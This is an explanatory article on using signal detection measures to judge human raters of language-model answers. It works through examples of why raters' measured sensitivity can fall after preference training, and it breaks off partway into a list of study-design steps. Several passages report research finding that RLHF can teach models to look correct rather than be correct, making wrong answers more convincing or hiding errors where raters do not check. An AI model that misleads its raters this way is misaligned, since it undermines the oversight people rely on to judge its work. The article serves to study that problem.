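# Why human raters' measured sensitivity can fall after preference training when the raters have not changed

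## How d′ is calculated when people judge a model's answers

Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", measures how well an observer tells two kinds of thing apart. It comes from signal detection theory, a statistical account of decisions under uncertainty. Psychologists first used the theory to study perception, such as whether a listener can hear a faint tone, and later applied it to memory, medical diagnosis, jury decisions and factory inspection. The theory also applies to people who check a language model's answers, where d′ measures how well they tell correct answers from wrong ones.

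When developers train a model further on human preferences, raters' d′ sometimes falls, even though the same people judge the answers before and after. d′ depends on the answers as well as on the people judging them, so training that changes the model's answers can lower d′ without any change in the raters' skill.

### What preference training rewards

Preference training teaches a language model to produce answers that people, or a model of people's judgments, rate highly. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Developers start with a model that can already follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between its answers and train a separate "reward model" to predict those preferences. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce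 answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers now usually combine RLHF with other methods, including reinforcement learning on tasks where software can check the result. The policy is the language model being judged, at any stage of training, and a rater is a person who decides whether its answers are correct.

The three steps test whether an answer is true only to the extent that the people giving the preferences checked it. Lambert points out that the preferred answer is often incorrect and only better than the alternatives shown. If every candidate is wrong, the person still picks one and the model learns from that choice.

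People also reward things other than correctness. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 29,347 answers from 21 models, rated by 1,396 people who had first said in a survey which qualities mattered to them. Length, formatting and refusal language, which were not in the survey, tracked the ratings at least as strongly as text-based measures of the qualities that were. The paper also cites work by Hosking and colleagues in which people judged assertive answers to be more factual than they were.

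Wen, Zhong and colleagues argue in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), a study of raters before and after RLHF, that a reward learned from human judgments inherits their weaknesses. The policy can earn a higher score by being right more often or by looking right more often. Lambert says one known effect of optimizing too hard against a reward model is wordy, confident-sounding answers that score well without being more helpful. A study has to measure how much this happened in a given training run.

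### The approval table

In the simplest kind of study, a rater sees a question and one answer, then approves the answer as correct or rejects it as wrong. Each judgment falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the answer was correct and whether the rater approved it. The counts below are for an invented panel that judged 100 correct and 100 wrong answers.

| | Rater approves | Rater rejects |
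|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | Hit (76) | Miss (24) |
| Answer is wrong | False alarm (24) | Correct rejection (76) |

A hit is the approval of a correct answer, and a false alarm is the approval of a wrong one. The hit rate H is the share of correct answers that raters approve, here 76 out of 100, or 0.76. The false-alarm rate F is the share of wrong answers that raters approve, here 0.24. Many AI papers, including the one by Wen and colleagues, call F the false positive rate. The miss rate is 1 − H and the correct-rejection rate is 1 − F, so H and F give all the information in the table except the number of answers in each row.

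Research on misinformation often uses the same mapping. In *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation*, for example, accepting a true item is a hit and accepting a false one is a false alarm. Work on human oversight of AI tends to reverse it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats the system's risky or faulty behaviour as the signal that a human monitor has to detect, so catching a fault would be a hit. Swapping the labels leaves d′ unchanged and reverses the sign of the criterion c. It also changes what the hit rate measures, so a reader needs to check the mapping before comparing hit rates across the two literatures.

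### From two rates to d′ and c

Signal detection theory assumes that each answer gives the rater some amount of evidence that it is correct, measured on a single scale. Correct answers give stronger evidence on average, but some wrong answers look better than some correct ones. The rater approves an answer whenever the evidence passes a threshold.

Only the rater has access to this evidence, but the approval rates are enough to calculate how far apart the two kinds of answer lie. The calculation uses the function z. For a proportion p, z(p) is the point on the standard normal curve (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) that has a proportion p of the area under the curve to its left. So z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Spreadsheets have this function built in (NORMSINV in Excel).

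Now put the evidence for wrong answers on a bell curve centred at 0, put the evidence for correct answers on a curve of the same width centred at d′, and call the threshold k. The share of wrong answers above the threshold is F, which makes z(F) equal to −k. The share of correct answers above it is H, which makes z(H) equal to d′ − k. Subtracting removes the threshold:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

This is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in units of their standard deviation. Adding the two z values and taking minus one half of the sum gives the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the curves, which is the criterion:

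c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

A c of 0 means that the threshold sits exactly halfway. Negative values mean lenient approval, positive values strict approval.

For the panel in the table, z(0.76) is 0.706 and z(0.24) is −0.706. Their difference gives a d′ of about 1.41, and their sum is zero, so c = 0. A d′ of 0 would mean that the raters could not tell correct from wrong answers at all. A rater with a d′ of 1.41, shown one correct and one wrong answer side by side, would pick the correct one about 84% of the time, according to a formula in Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*. At half that d′, the rater would pick the correct one about 69% of the time.

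This calculation assumes that the evidence for correct and for wrong answers follows normal distributions with equal variance. One pair of rates is not enough to test this assumption.

The function z has no finite value at 0 or 1, so the formula can't give a finite d′ for a rater who approves every correct answer or rejects every wrong one. With twenty answers per rater, this happens often. A common correction is to add half a judgment to each of the four cells before computing the rates. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, works through a case with 47 hits in 60 signal trials and 21 false alarms in 60 noise trials. The plain formula gives a d′ of 1.17 and the corrected one gives 1.15, so the correction changes d′ little with counts like these.

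Papers define "c" differently. Landy measures it from the centre of the noise curve (here, the wrong answers) instead of the midpoint between the two curves, which would change the worked example's 0 to 0.71. Stanislaw and Todorov use the formula above but mention that some authors omit the minus sign. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), a recent analysis of the Turing test, keeps the minus sign. Because of these differences, it helps to check a paper's formula before interpreting the sign of c.

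### Why percent correct and F alone mislead

Raters' accuracy and the share of wrong answers they approve are simpler to report than d′, but both change when raters merely become more willing to approve. Here is the same panel next to two others, each again judging equal numbers of correct and wrong answers.

| Panel | H | F | Percent correct | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.76 | 0.24 | 76% | 1.41 | 0 |
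| Lenient | 0.92 | 0.50 | 71% | 1.41 | −0.70 |
| Less sensitive | 0.76 | 0.50 | 63% | 0.71 | −0.35 |

The lenient panel approves twice as many wrong answers as the neutral one and scores five points lower on percent correct, but it is no worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. It has lowered its threshold for approval, so it also approves more of the correct answers, 92%. The less sensitive panel has the same F as the lenient panel, 0.50, but only half the sensitivity. A rise in F from 0.24 to 0.50 therefore can't show whether a panel has become more lenient or less sensitive without H, the share of correct answers it approves.

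Percent correct also depends on the share of answers that are correct, which training can change. If that share rises to 80%, the neutral panel still scores 76%, but the lenient panel's score rises to about 84% even though its H and F are unchanged. d′ avoids this problem because it is calculated from H and F, and each of those rates is taken within its own row of the table.

Raters can even be right to become more lenient when the policy improves, because the best threshold depends on how common correct answers are and how bad each kind of mistake is. For a rater who has a d′ of 1.41, knows that 80% of the answers are correct, and minds both kinds of mistake equally, the best criterion under signal detection theory is about −0.98. At that criterion, the rater approves 95% of the correct answers and 61% of the wrong ones. Moving there from the midpoint raises F from 0.24 to 0.61, but it leaves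 sensitivity unchanged and reduces the total number of mistakes. According to Landy, real people tend to shift their threshold in the right direction but by less than the optimal amount, so the rise in F would probably be smaller in an actual study, though it would still look alarming in a paper that reported only the false positive rate.

Researchers in other fields have also mistaken changes in threshold for changes in sensitivity, and vice versa. Factory inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift wears on, which looks like failing attention. Stanislaw and Todorov note that the usual cause is a change in the inspectors' threshold for calling an item faulty, and that remedies aimed at the threshold would fail if sensitivity were the real problem.

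The opposite error is to mistake greater caution for improvement. Bad News is a game meant to help players resist misinformation. *Re-examining the bad news game* describes a re-analysis by Modirrousta-Galian and Higham of all the data then available on the game. In all but two cases, the game made players more inclined to call news false but no better at telling true items from false ones. Someone who looked only at the false headlines would have seen players accept fewer of them and concluded that the game worked.

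### Where the verdicts "correct" and "wrong" come from

To calculate H and F, a study must first sort the answers into correct and wrong. The verdict it treats as true for each answer is called the reference label. This label has to come from a source better able to judge the answer than the raters, usually one with more time or better tools. For reading questions, Wen and colleagues used the verdict of three to five people working without a time limit. For computer programs, they used automatic tests, averaging 34 per problem.

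Without reference labels, a study can measure only the overall approval rate, which can rise because the policy gives more correct answers. If the neutral panel from the table judges answers from a policy that is right 70% of the time instead of 50%, its approval rate rises from 50% to about 60%, while H and F stay the same.

Errors in the labels directly affect the measured d′. Suppose one label in ten is wrong, at random, in both the group marked correct and the group marked wrong. The neutral panel judges as well as before, but one tenth of the answers marked correct are actually wrong, and the panel approves those at the lower rate for wrong answers. The measured H falls from 0.76 to about 0.71, the measured F rises from 0.24 to about 0.29, and d′ falls from 1.41 to 1.10.

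Label errors are seldom random. An incomplete test suite can pass a program that fails on unusual inputs. If a careful rater spots the bug and rejects the program, the study records a miss because the program was labeled correct, and this makes the measured d′ too low. If the expert panel and the raters both accept the same bad argument, the study records a hit, which makes d′ too high. Comparing two policies requires labels that are about equally reliable for both, because noisier labels for the later policy will lower its d′ even if the raters judge both equally well.

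## Why one d′ describes the rater and the answers together

The answers help determine both the distance between the two bell curves and their width, so even perfect reference labels would not show why d′ fell. A simple model of how a rater reaches a verdict separates the answers' contribution from the rater's.

### A rater who uses one cue

Suppose that answers have one visible property, the cue, that is higher on average in correct answers than in wrong ones. An example is how well the steps of an argument fit together. The cue also varies within each group, because some correct answers are clumsy and some wrong ones are neat. The model assumes that this "answer variance" is the same for both groups.

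A rater who reads an answer forms an impression equal to the cue plus an error. People skim, get tired and lose track of the argument, so the same answer can make a better impression on Monday than on Tuesday. The error averages zero and doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct. Its variance is the "rater noise variance". The rater approves the answer if the impression is above a cutoff.

Because the error averages zero, it leaves the mean impression of each group where the cue put it. The variances of two independent quantities add, so the impressions within a group have a variance equal to the answer variance plus the rater noise variance. Dividing the distance between the two means by the standard deviation gives:

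d′ = (mean cue of correct answers − mean cue of wrong answers) / √(answer variance + rater noise variance)

The numerator and the answer variance belong to the answers. Only the rater noise variance belongs to the rater.

Murray, Patel and Yee (2015), in *Posterior Probability Matching and Human Perceptual Decision Making*, use the same split for people who look for faint shapes in visual noise. Part of the evidence comes from the picture and the rest from random fluctuation inside the observer. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, the name "sensitivity" comes from the theory's origins in perception, where a tone sounds louder to a listener with more sensitive hearing. The name suits an experiment in which every listener hears the same tones, but it can mislead in a study of preference training, where the answers differ between the two measurements.

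### Two causes with the same result

Suppose the mean cue is 2 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, both variances are 1, and the cutoff is 1. The standard deviation of the impressions is then √2, or about 1.41. The mean for correct answers is 0.71 standard deviations above the cutoff, so H is 0.76, and the mean for wrong answers is the same distance below it, so F is 0.24. These are the neutral panel's rates from the previous section, and they give a d′ of 1.41.

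In Case A, training makes the wrong answers more convincing and raises their mean cue from 0 to 1. The raters read as carefully as before and keep the same cutoff. They still approve 76% of the correct answers, but the average wrong answer is now at the cutoff, so they approve half of the wrong ones and d′ falls to 0.71.

In Case B, the answers stay the same and the raters get worse, perhaps because they have less time. Their noise variance rises from 1 to 7, and they lower their cutoff from 1 to 0. The standard deviation of the impressions is now √8, or about 2.83. The mean for correct answers is 2 units above the cutoff, which is again 0.71 standard deviations, and the mean for wrong answers is at the cutoff. H is 0.76, F is 0.50 and d′ is 0.71, as in Case A.

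| | Mean cue, correct | Mean cue, wrong | Answer variance | Rater noise variance | Cutoff | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Case A | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.71 | −0.35 |
| Case B | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.71 | −0.35 |
| Mixture | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.71 | −0.35 |

The last row shows that a mixture of the two causes also gives the same rates, as do endless other mixtures. Recruiting more raters or collecting more answers would not distinguish between them, because a larger sample only estimates the same two rates more precisely. *A tutorial on cue combination and Signal Detection Theory* (Jones, 2016) explains that the definition of d′ contains two means and two variances, and H and F cannot determine all four. Setting the wrong answers' mean to 0 and the standard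 deviation to 1, as in the previous section, does not affect d′, but it removes the difference between a smaller gap and larger noise.

For any H and F, some pair of mean cues for correct and wrong answers gives exactly those rates with the rater's noise and cutoff held fixed. A change in the answers can therefore produce the same rates as a change in the rater, even when the noise and cutoff don't change together as they do in Case B. If only the noise changes, H falls to 0.64 and F rises to 0.36. These rates differ from those in Case A, but they also result if the rater stays the same and the mean cue falls to 1.5 for correct answers and rises to 0.5 for wrong ones.

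Case B is also rather extreme. The raters' noise has a standard deviation about 2.6 times that of the answers, while Murray and colleagues treat ratios from 0 to 2 as typical of human observers. That range comes from perception experiments and may not apply to people checking an argument or a program. Even if it does, it rules out only the pure form of Case B, because the ratio in the mixture is 1.9.

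### Why c moves when the cutoff does not

In Case A, the raters' cutoff stayed the same, but c fell from 0 to −0.35 because it is measured from the midpoint, which rose from 1 to 1.5 when the wrong answers improved. In Case B, the midpoint stayed at 1 and the raters lowered their cutoff. Concluding from c that "raters became more lenient" would be right in Case B but wrong in Case A.

The same problem arises when d′ does not change. Without other evidence, a change in c shows only that the cutoff moved relative to the answers, not which of the two moved. A lower cutoff is the natural explanation for the lenient panel's rates in the previous section, but the rates would be exactly the same if the raters had kept their cutoff at 1 and training had raised the mean cue by 1 in both correct and wrong answers, for instance by making all of them more polished.

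Perception researchers have argued about this for years. *Sensory and decision-making processes underlying perceptual adaptation* notes that signal detection theory gives the criterion's position relative to the observer's internal responses, but not the absolute position of either. In *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*, Witt, Taylor and colleagues dispute the common inference that perception hasn't changed if bias changes but d′ doesn't. Some researchers use evidence other than hit and false-alarm rates. For example, *Perceptual Bias in Motion Discrimination* interprets a shift in c as a change in what people perceived because a pattern in their brain activity accompanied it.

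Others resolve the ambiguity by assumption, sometimes with little discussion. *Concerns with the SDT approach to causal conditional reasoning* criticises an analysis of how people judge logical arguments. People may accept an argument with a believable conclusion because it feels stronger, or because they relax their standards for it. The analysis set the main effect of believability on felt strength to zero in advance, so the effect had to be explained by a change in standards. A study of preference training makes the same kind of assumption if it takes the raters' cutoff, or their skill, to be constant.

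### The same ambiguity in test scores

A low average on an exam can mean a weak class or a hard exam. Item response theory, the branch of statistics behind many standardised tests, models each response as a product of the person and the item together. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, applied to raters:

P(correct verdict) = logistic(ability − difficulty)

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−x), turns any number x into a probability, with logistic(0) equal to 0.5. *Maximum likelihood estimation in the sparse Rasch model* (2025) points out that adding the same constant to the rater's ability and the answer's difficulty leaves the probability unchanged. Scoring a rater with this model therefore requires an extra convention, such as setting the average difficulty to zero.

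In Cases A and B alike, the share of correct verdicts falls from 76% to 63%. On the logistic scale, ability minus difficulty falls from 1.15 to 0.53, a drop of 0.62. Perhaps difficulty rose by 0.62, perhaps ability fell by 0.62, or perhaps each contributed half. The raters may even have improved: if their ability rose by 1 while difficulty rose by 1.62, the share of correct verdicts would still drop to 63%. (This version of the model predicts correct verdicts, so unlike d′ it does not separate skill from leniency. The ambiguity between rater and answer is the same.)

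Test designers deal with this by having people respond to overlapping sets of items. The paper on the sparse Rasch model treats people and items as points in a network, with a line between each person and every item they responded to. If the network is connected, a single convention puts everyone on a common scale. *Rating the Raters* (2026) uses an extended Rasch model in this way to put raters, survey questions and the comments being evaluated on one scale.

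A before-and-after study often lacks the overlap needed to compare raters' ability. If that ability may have changed, we have to treat each rater as two raters, one before preference training and one after. Each judged only the answers from their own period, so the network of raters and answers splits into two unconnected parts, each with its own free constant. No statistical method can compare ability across the two parts unless we assume that the raters stayed the same, or unless the study includes an anchor set, a fixed set of answers that people judge at both times.

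### Raters who weigh several cues

Real raters use more than one cue. They may notice an answer's tone, its length, whether a program looks complete and whether a figure matches the source. In a standard model, the rater gives each cue a weight and adds the results. As Jones sets out, the gap in the total between correct and wrong answers is then the sum of the gaps on the separate cues, each multiplied by that cue's weight. If the cues are independent, their variances also add, each multiplied by the square of the cue's weight. The rater's own noise adds further variance.

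The gaps are properties of the answers and the weights are properties of the rater, so the numerator of d′ no longer depends on the answers alone. Training that makes wrong answers sound as confident as correct ones lowers d′ for raters who rely on tone but doesn't change it for raters who ignore tone. Laubrock (2026) draws the same distinction in *Represented but misread* using the lens model, a psychological account that separates how valid a cue is from how a judge uses it.

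Even with only one cue, we can't tell from a fall in d′ alone whether rater noise has increased or the rater is giving the cue less weight. If a rater's noise stays the same but the rater gives the cue 38% of its former weight, d′ falls by as much as if the noise variance had risen from 1 to 7. A similar ambiguity arises in vision research. Baker (2013), in *What Is the Primary Cause of Individual Differences in Contrast Sensitivity?*, added visual noise to a display to find out why two people differed in their ability to see faint patterns. The results suggested that one had about twice as much internal noise as the other. Baker then showed that a difference in how strongly the visual system responds to weak patterns would have produced the same curves. In data from 18 earlier studies, that second explanation fitted better for 95 of 138 pairs of people.

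*What Do Contrast Threshold Equivalent Noise Studies Actually Measure?* (Baldwin, Baker and Hess, 2016) reports the same confusion within individuals. People see fine stripes less easily than broad ones, and the added-noise method attributes the difference to internal noise. A second experiment on the same five people traced it to a weaker response to the fine stripes, partly because of the eye's optics. So even when a study has shown that the rater changed, "more noise" may be the wrong description of the change.

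People do not always put the most weight on the most useful cues. In *Detection of visual signals consisting of multiple information sources*, observers saw three, six, nine or fifteen display elements, some more informative than others. With three elements, they gave the more informative ones extra weight, but only a little compared with what the best strategy would give. With six or more, they weighted all the elements equally.

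Some observers use a single cue and ignore the rest. Jones lists several reasons: a poor cue may be easier to attend to, a run of lucky guesses may make it look better than it is, and using a second cue may not seem worth the effort. All of these reasons apply to a rater who has two minutes per answer. If that rater uses only one cue, their d′ is the d′ of that cue, however much evidence the rest of the answer contains.

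You usually cannot tell from d′ which strategy a rater uses. Jones compares fourteen strategies for combining two cues and finds seven consistent with a 25% gain in d′ from the second cue. Even to tell with 95% confidence whether a person uses one cue or makes a separate decision on each of two cues, researchers need at least 400 trials, or seven people with 50 trials each.

### Comparing raters with an ideal observer

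In 1958 Wilson Tanner and Theodore Birdsall described a way to allow for the difficulty of the task. They compared a real observer with an ideal observer, a hypothetical judge that makes the best possible use of the information available. The observer's efficiency, written η (eta), is:

η = (d′ observed / d′ ideal)²

An observer with an efficiency of 1 wastes no information. The ASA Standards entry *efficiency of a detector* defines η as the signal-to-noise energy ratio that an ideal detector needs, divided by the ratio that the real detector needs for the same performance. In the simplest listening task, d′ is proportional to a sound's amplitude and energy to the amplitude squared, which is why the ratio of d′ values is squared. A listener with an efficiency of 0.5 needs twice as much energy as an ideal detector for the same performance.

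In the one-cue model, the ideal observer has no noise of its own, so only the answer variance limits it. Its d′ starts at 2, and the raters' efficiency is (1.41/2)², or 0.5. In Case A, the ideal observer's d′ falls to 1 and the raters' d′ falls in proportion, so efficiency stays at 0.5. In Case B, the ideal observer's d′ stays at 2 and efficiency falls to 0.125. Efficiency therefore distinguishes the two cases, which H and F could not do.

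Efficiency is attractive mainly because, as Gold, Abbey and colleagues (2009) say in *Ideal Observers and Efficiency*, it separates the information available in a task from the observer's ability to use it. They also say that differences in efficiency between conditions must come from processes within the observer. The information is indeed lost there, but a difference in efficiency doesn't imply that the observer has changed.

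Suppose answers have two cues, each with a variance of 1. One is a surface cue, such as a neat layout, and the raters rely on it entirely. The other is a detail they never check, such as whether a program handles an empty list. At the start, the mean difference between correct and wrong answers is 2 on the surface cue and 0 on the unchecked one. In Case C, training reduces the surface difference to 1 and raises the unchecked one to 1.73. For an ideal observer with independent cues, the squares of the separate d′ values add, so its d′ is √(1 + 3), which is still 2. The answers therefore contain as much evidence of error as before, but the raters' d′ halves because they use only the surface cue.

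| | What changed | Raters' d′ | Ideal d′ | η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1.41 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Case A | Answers contain less evidence of error | 0.71 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Case B | Raters are noisier | 0.71 | 2 | 0.125 |
| Case C | Evidence is where raters do not look | 0.71 | 2 | 0.125 |

The raters in Case C have the same weights, noise and cutoff as at the start, yet their efficiency falls exactly as far as in Case B. Efficiency, too, therefore depends on both the rater and the answers, because it reflects how well the rater's habits match the evidence in the answers.

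The example moved evidence from one place to another to keep the arithmetic simple, but training can have the same effect without adding any evidence. Suppose the gap on the unchecked cue stays at 2 while the surface gap shrinks from 2 to 1. The ideal observer's d′ then falls from 2.83 to 2.24, and the raters' efficiency falls from 0.25 to 0.10. This version may be more realistic, since tidying the code around a bug doesn't fix the bug.

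According to Geisler (1989), in *Sequential Ideal-Observer Analysis of Visual Discriminations*, when a change in the stimuli affects human and ideal performance differently, people are failing to use some of the information. This difference does not show whether they used that information before the change.

*Beyond pass or fail*, the analysis of the Turing test, found signs that GPT-5's answers contained less evidence of their source than GPT-4's, and that some of the evidence was in places people didn't expect. Each participant read a short story and two answers to a question about it, one written by a person and one by a GPT model, and was told to pick out either the human's answer or the AI's. People's d′ fell from 1.36 with GPT-4 to 0.77 with GPT-5 when they were looking for the AI's answer, and from 1.10 to 0.27 when they were looking for the human's. A statistical classifier that used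 features such as length, typos and punctuation could still tell the two sources apart with 98% accuracy for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5.

So the later answers contained somewhat less evidence of their source, at least in those features, but plenty remained, and the main cues had changed. GPT-4's answers were longer than people's, while GPT-5's could be recognized mainly by their dense punctuation and lack of typos. Participants still put substantial weight on length. GPT-5 itself reached a d′ of about 2 when it judged the same pairs. *Beyond pass or fail* concerns authorship, and every answer in it was correct, so it is only an analogy for judging correctness. It also used different participants for the two models, about 1,900 for each, so the groups themselves may have differed.

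Nobody can calculate an ideal observer for essays or programs the way vision researchers do for spots of light. Geisler warned that measuring the information in most real-world tasks might be impossible, because it depends on the whole set of possible stimuli and how often each occurs. The word "ideal" is also a problem, because an ideal judge with unlimited time could redo a sum and never make a mistake. Its d′ would be infinite, and every human rater's efficiency would be zero both before and after training.

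The comparison is more useful when the ideal observer shares some of the raters' limits. Gold and colleagues describe such constrained ideal observers, which perform as well as their limits allow. In Case C, an ideal observer that sees only the surface cue has a d′ of 2 at the start and 1 after training. The raters' efficiency relative to this observer is 0.5 both times, so their use of that cue did not change. In Case B, their efficiency on the same comparison still drops to 0.125. A researcher can use this difference to tell the two cases apart, but only if they already know which cues the raters use.

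### What a negative d′ means

Random noise in the raters increases the denominator of d′ but doesn't change the numerator. With a rater noise variance of 100, the d′ in the original example is 0.20. More noise brings d′ closer to zero but never below it, because a rater who guesses approves correct and wrong answers equally often.

d′ is negative when raters approve wrong answers more often than correct ones. If training raised the mean cue of wrong answers to 3 and left that of correct answers at 2, the original raters would approve 92% of the wrong answers and 76% of the correct ones, for a d′ of −0.71. They would still be sensitive to a real difference between the answers, since reversing all their verdicts would give a d′ of +0.71.

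Leniency cannot explain this result either. In a study by Laubrock, language models judged whether a person or an AI had written a text. Sensitivity below chance in this task means that the judge's evidence for "AI" is stronger in human texts than in AI texts. Laubrock explains that a bias towards one answer cannot cause this, because it affects all texts alike.

That reading requires a reliably negative d′. Stanislaw and Todorov give two simpler explanations for a negative value, sampling error and people pressing "yes" when they mean "no". With a true d′ of zero and 100 independent judgments of each kind of answer, the standard error is about 0.18, so a measured d′ of −0.2 would not be unusual. A researcher who accidentally swaps the reference labels but not the verdicts will also get a negative d′ from good raters.

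As a judge in the Turing test study, GPT-4 had a d′ of −1.11 when asked which of two answers a person had written, and 0.79 when asked which answer in the same pairs an AI had written. Length explains much of the difference, because the AI's answers were usually longer and GPT-4 tended to pick the longer answer under both questions.

Tiredness or carelessness alone therefore cannot explain a reliably negative d′, but the score does not show whether the raters or the answers changed. Raters may have trusted a confident tone all along, and training may have made the wrong answers sound more confident. Or the raters may have started to rely on a cue that was always misleading. Laubrock changed the judge, in this case a model, by adding about 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news texts to its training data. The model became better at recognising AI authorship in newspaper articles and textbook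 summaries, but the same training reversed its judgments of chat messages.

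## How to test whether the raters changed

Raters can change too, and there is strong reason to suspect them when d′ falls. Many studies collect judgments of the old policy in one round and judgments of the new policy weeks or months later. In between, the raters have read hundreds more answers, and a long run of good ones may have led them to check less. Some raters have left and been replaced. Others have come to rely on AI in their own work, and a few may be pasting the study's questions into a chatbot. Any of these changes could lower d′ even if the answers stayed the same, and all of them could happen in the same panel.

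### How raters get worse

Psychologists have studied fatigue the longest. In 1948 N. H. Mackworth found that people watching for brief, occasional targets miss more of them after the first half hour. A break, a telephone call or feedback on their performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging them to pay attention had no effect. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the research since then, much of it on whether tired watchers lose sensitivity or just become less willing to report a target. A drop in the share of targets detected could have either cause, as Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) explain in *Beyond detection rate*.

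Early research mostly found a change in watchers' criterion rather than their sensitivity. Swets, one of the founders of signal detection theory, concluded in the 1970s that watchers consistently became stricter about what they would call a target. Where d′ fell significantly, it fell by about 20%, which would take a panel from 1.41 to about 1.13. Reviewers at the time found such losses mainly in tasks where a new item appeared at least every 2.5 seconds. A 1995 meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions by See and colleagues found them in a much wider range of tasks, with an average effect size of 0.71. That figure is the loss divided by a measure of each experiment's statistical error, not the drop in d′ itself.

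Some of the measured loss may come from lapses, periods when a person stops attending altogether. When researchers re-analysed one large data set with a model that allowed for lapses, they found evidence for lapses instead of a loss of sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate accept that such artefacts occur but deny that they explain every measured loss.

A lapse can easily look like a loss of skill. Suppose a rater with the neutral panel's rates starts approving one answer in five without reading it, but judges the rest as well as before. H rises from 0.76 to 0.81, F rises from 0.24 to 0.39, and d′ falls from 1.41 to 1.14. This drop is close to Swets's 20%.

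Trust in a good policy could have the same effect. In a 1969 experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun, the share of items that were targets ranged from 2% to 36%. People reported fewer targets, both real and imagined, when targets were rare. A rater's targets are errors, so a better policy should make raters more lenient, which changes c but not d′. Trust lowers d′ only if raters check less carefully or stop checking. Approving answers unread would lower d′ from 1.41 to 0.71 only if raters did it for about 70% of answers, and H would then rise to 0.93. Unread approvals alone therefore can't explain a halved d′ when H has stayed at 0.76.

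Relying on AI may also erode the skill itself. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* looked for direct evidence of this among clinicians and found it in only one study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025). They compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before four Polish centres introduced an AI polyp detector with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The same 19 experienced doctors worked in both periods. The share of procedures in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the fall, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points).

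A detection rate depends on the patients as well as the doctor, much as d′ depends on the answers as well as the rater. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. Zhou (2025), reviewing the study in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks the patients probably differed in other ways too. Zhou also notes that the study didn't report how long the doctors looked, and doctors who look for less time may find less without having lost skill. If the doctors had judged the same recorded examinations before and after, the patients could not have explained a difference.

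A larger study found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. The doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 29.7% of procedures before a period of AI use, 31.5% during it and 30.0% afterwards. The two studies are compatible because the Polish doctors were still using AI in other procedures when Budzyń and colleagues measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade after doctors stop using AI.

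Their result also shows how a real loss could stay hidden. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did only 14, 17 and 25 procedures in the last phase, too few to reveal a modest change. The less experienced doctors also gained an average of about 17 months of practice between the first and last phases, which could have offset a loss. Raters may likewise improve with practice while something else makes them worse.

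Drift over weeks has been theorized more than measured. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), is a framework for auditing the "state" of raters, meaning their mood, attention and self-control while they work. It proposes that long exposure to distressing material could change what raters prefer, and that raters with the same employer and schedule could change together. The paper does not measure raters, and it concerns preferences between answers rather than judgments of correctness. Even so, a study can follow its advice to keep rater IDs and timestamps, then look for drift within sessions, drift over calendar time, and sudden shifts across many raters when the instructions change. The drift hypothesis loses support if ratings stay stable once the analysis accounts for topic, model version and instructions.

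Turnover can lower a panel's d′ even if no individual rater gets worse. Suppose half of the neutral panel leaves, and the replacements approve 64% of correct answers and 36% of wrong ones, a d′ of 0.72. The new panel's pooled rates are 70% and 30%, and its d′ is 1.05. Panel membership also affects the results when raters give opinions. In *Position*, a paper on whether preference data reflect real preferences, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent raters from a data set on harmful content, which changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of the prompts.

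If a rater secretly uses a chatbot to answer, the study measures the chatbot's judgment instead of the rater's. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) gave the same survey to about 50 people on each of two crowdsourcing platforms in the summer of 2025. They flagged likely AI use in under 10% of responses on Prolific and over 80% on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They could not be certain which responses were AI-written, but a difference that large means a study that changes platforms between waves may also change whether people or chatbots are making the judgments.

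In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected free-text responses from crowd workers. Of these researchers, 44 had seen AI-written responses, and more than half of the 100 had used crowd workers to evaluate model outputs.

These surveys concern written responses, where pasted text can suggest AI use. In a 2023 study of 168 Prolific workers, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, a classifier flagged 55% of the summaries whose writers had copied text and 9% of the others. A rater who clicks "correct" or "wrong" leaves no such trace, so researchers may want to ask for a typed reason and log the keystrokes. Secret AI use won't necessarily lower d′, since a strong model may judge better than the rater. But if the chatbot's developer updates it between waves, the panel's d′ can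 change even though every rater ID is the same.

### Designing the comparison

If both policies are available at the same time, a researcher can deal with most of these causes before collecting any judgments:

1. Use the same raters for both policies, and analyse only those who complete the study. This excludes turnover. It also prevents a false difference if the weaker raters drop out halfway.
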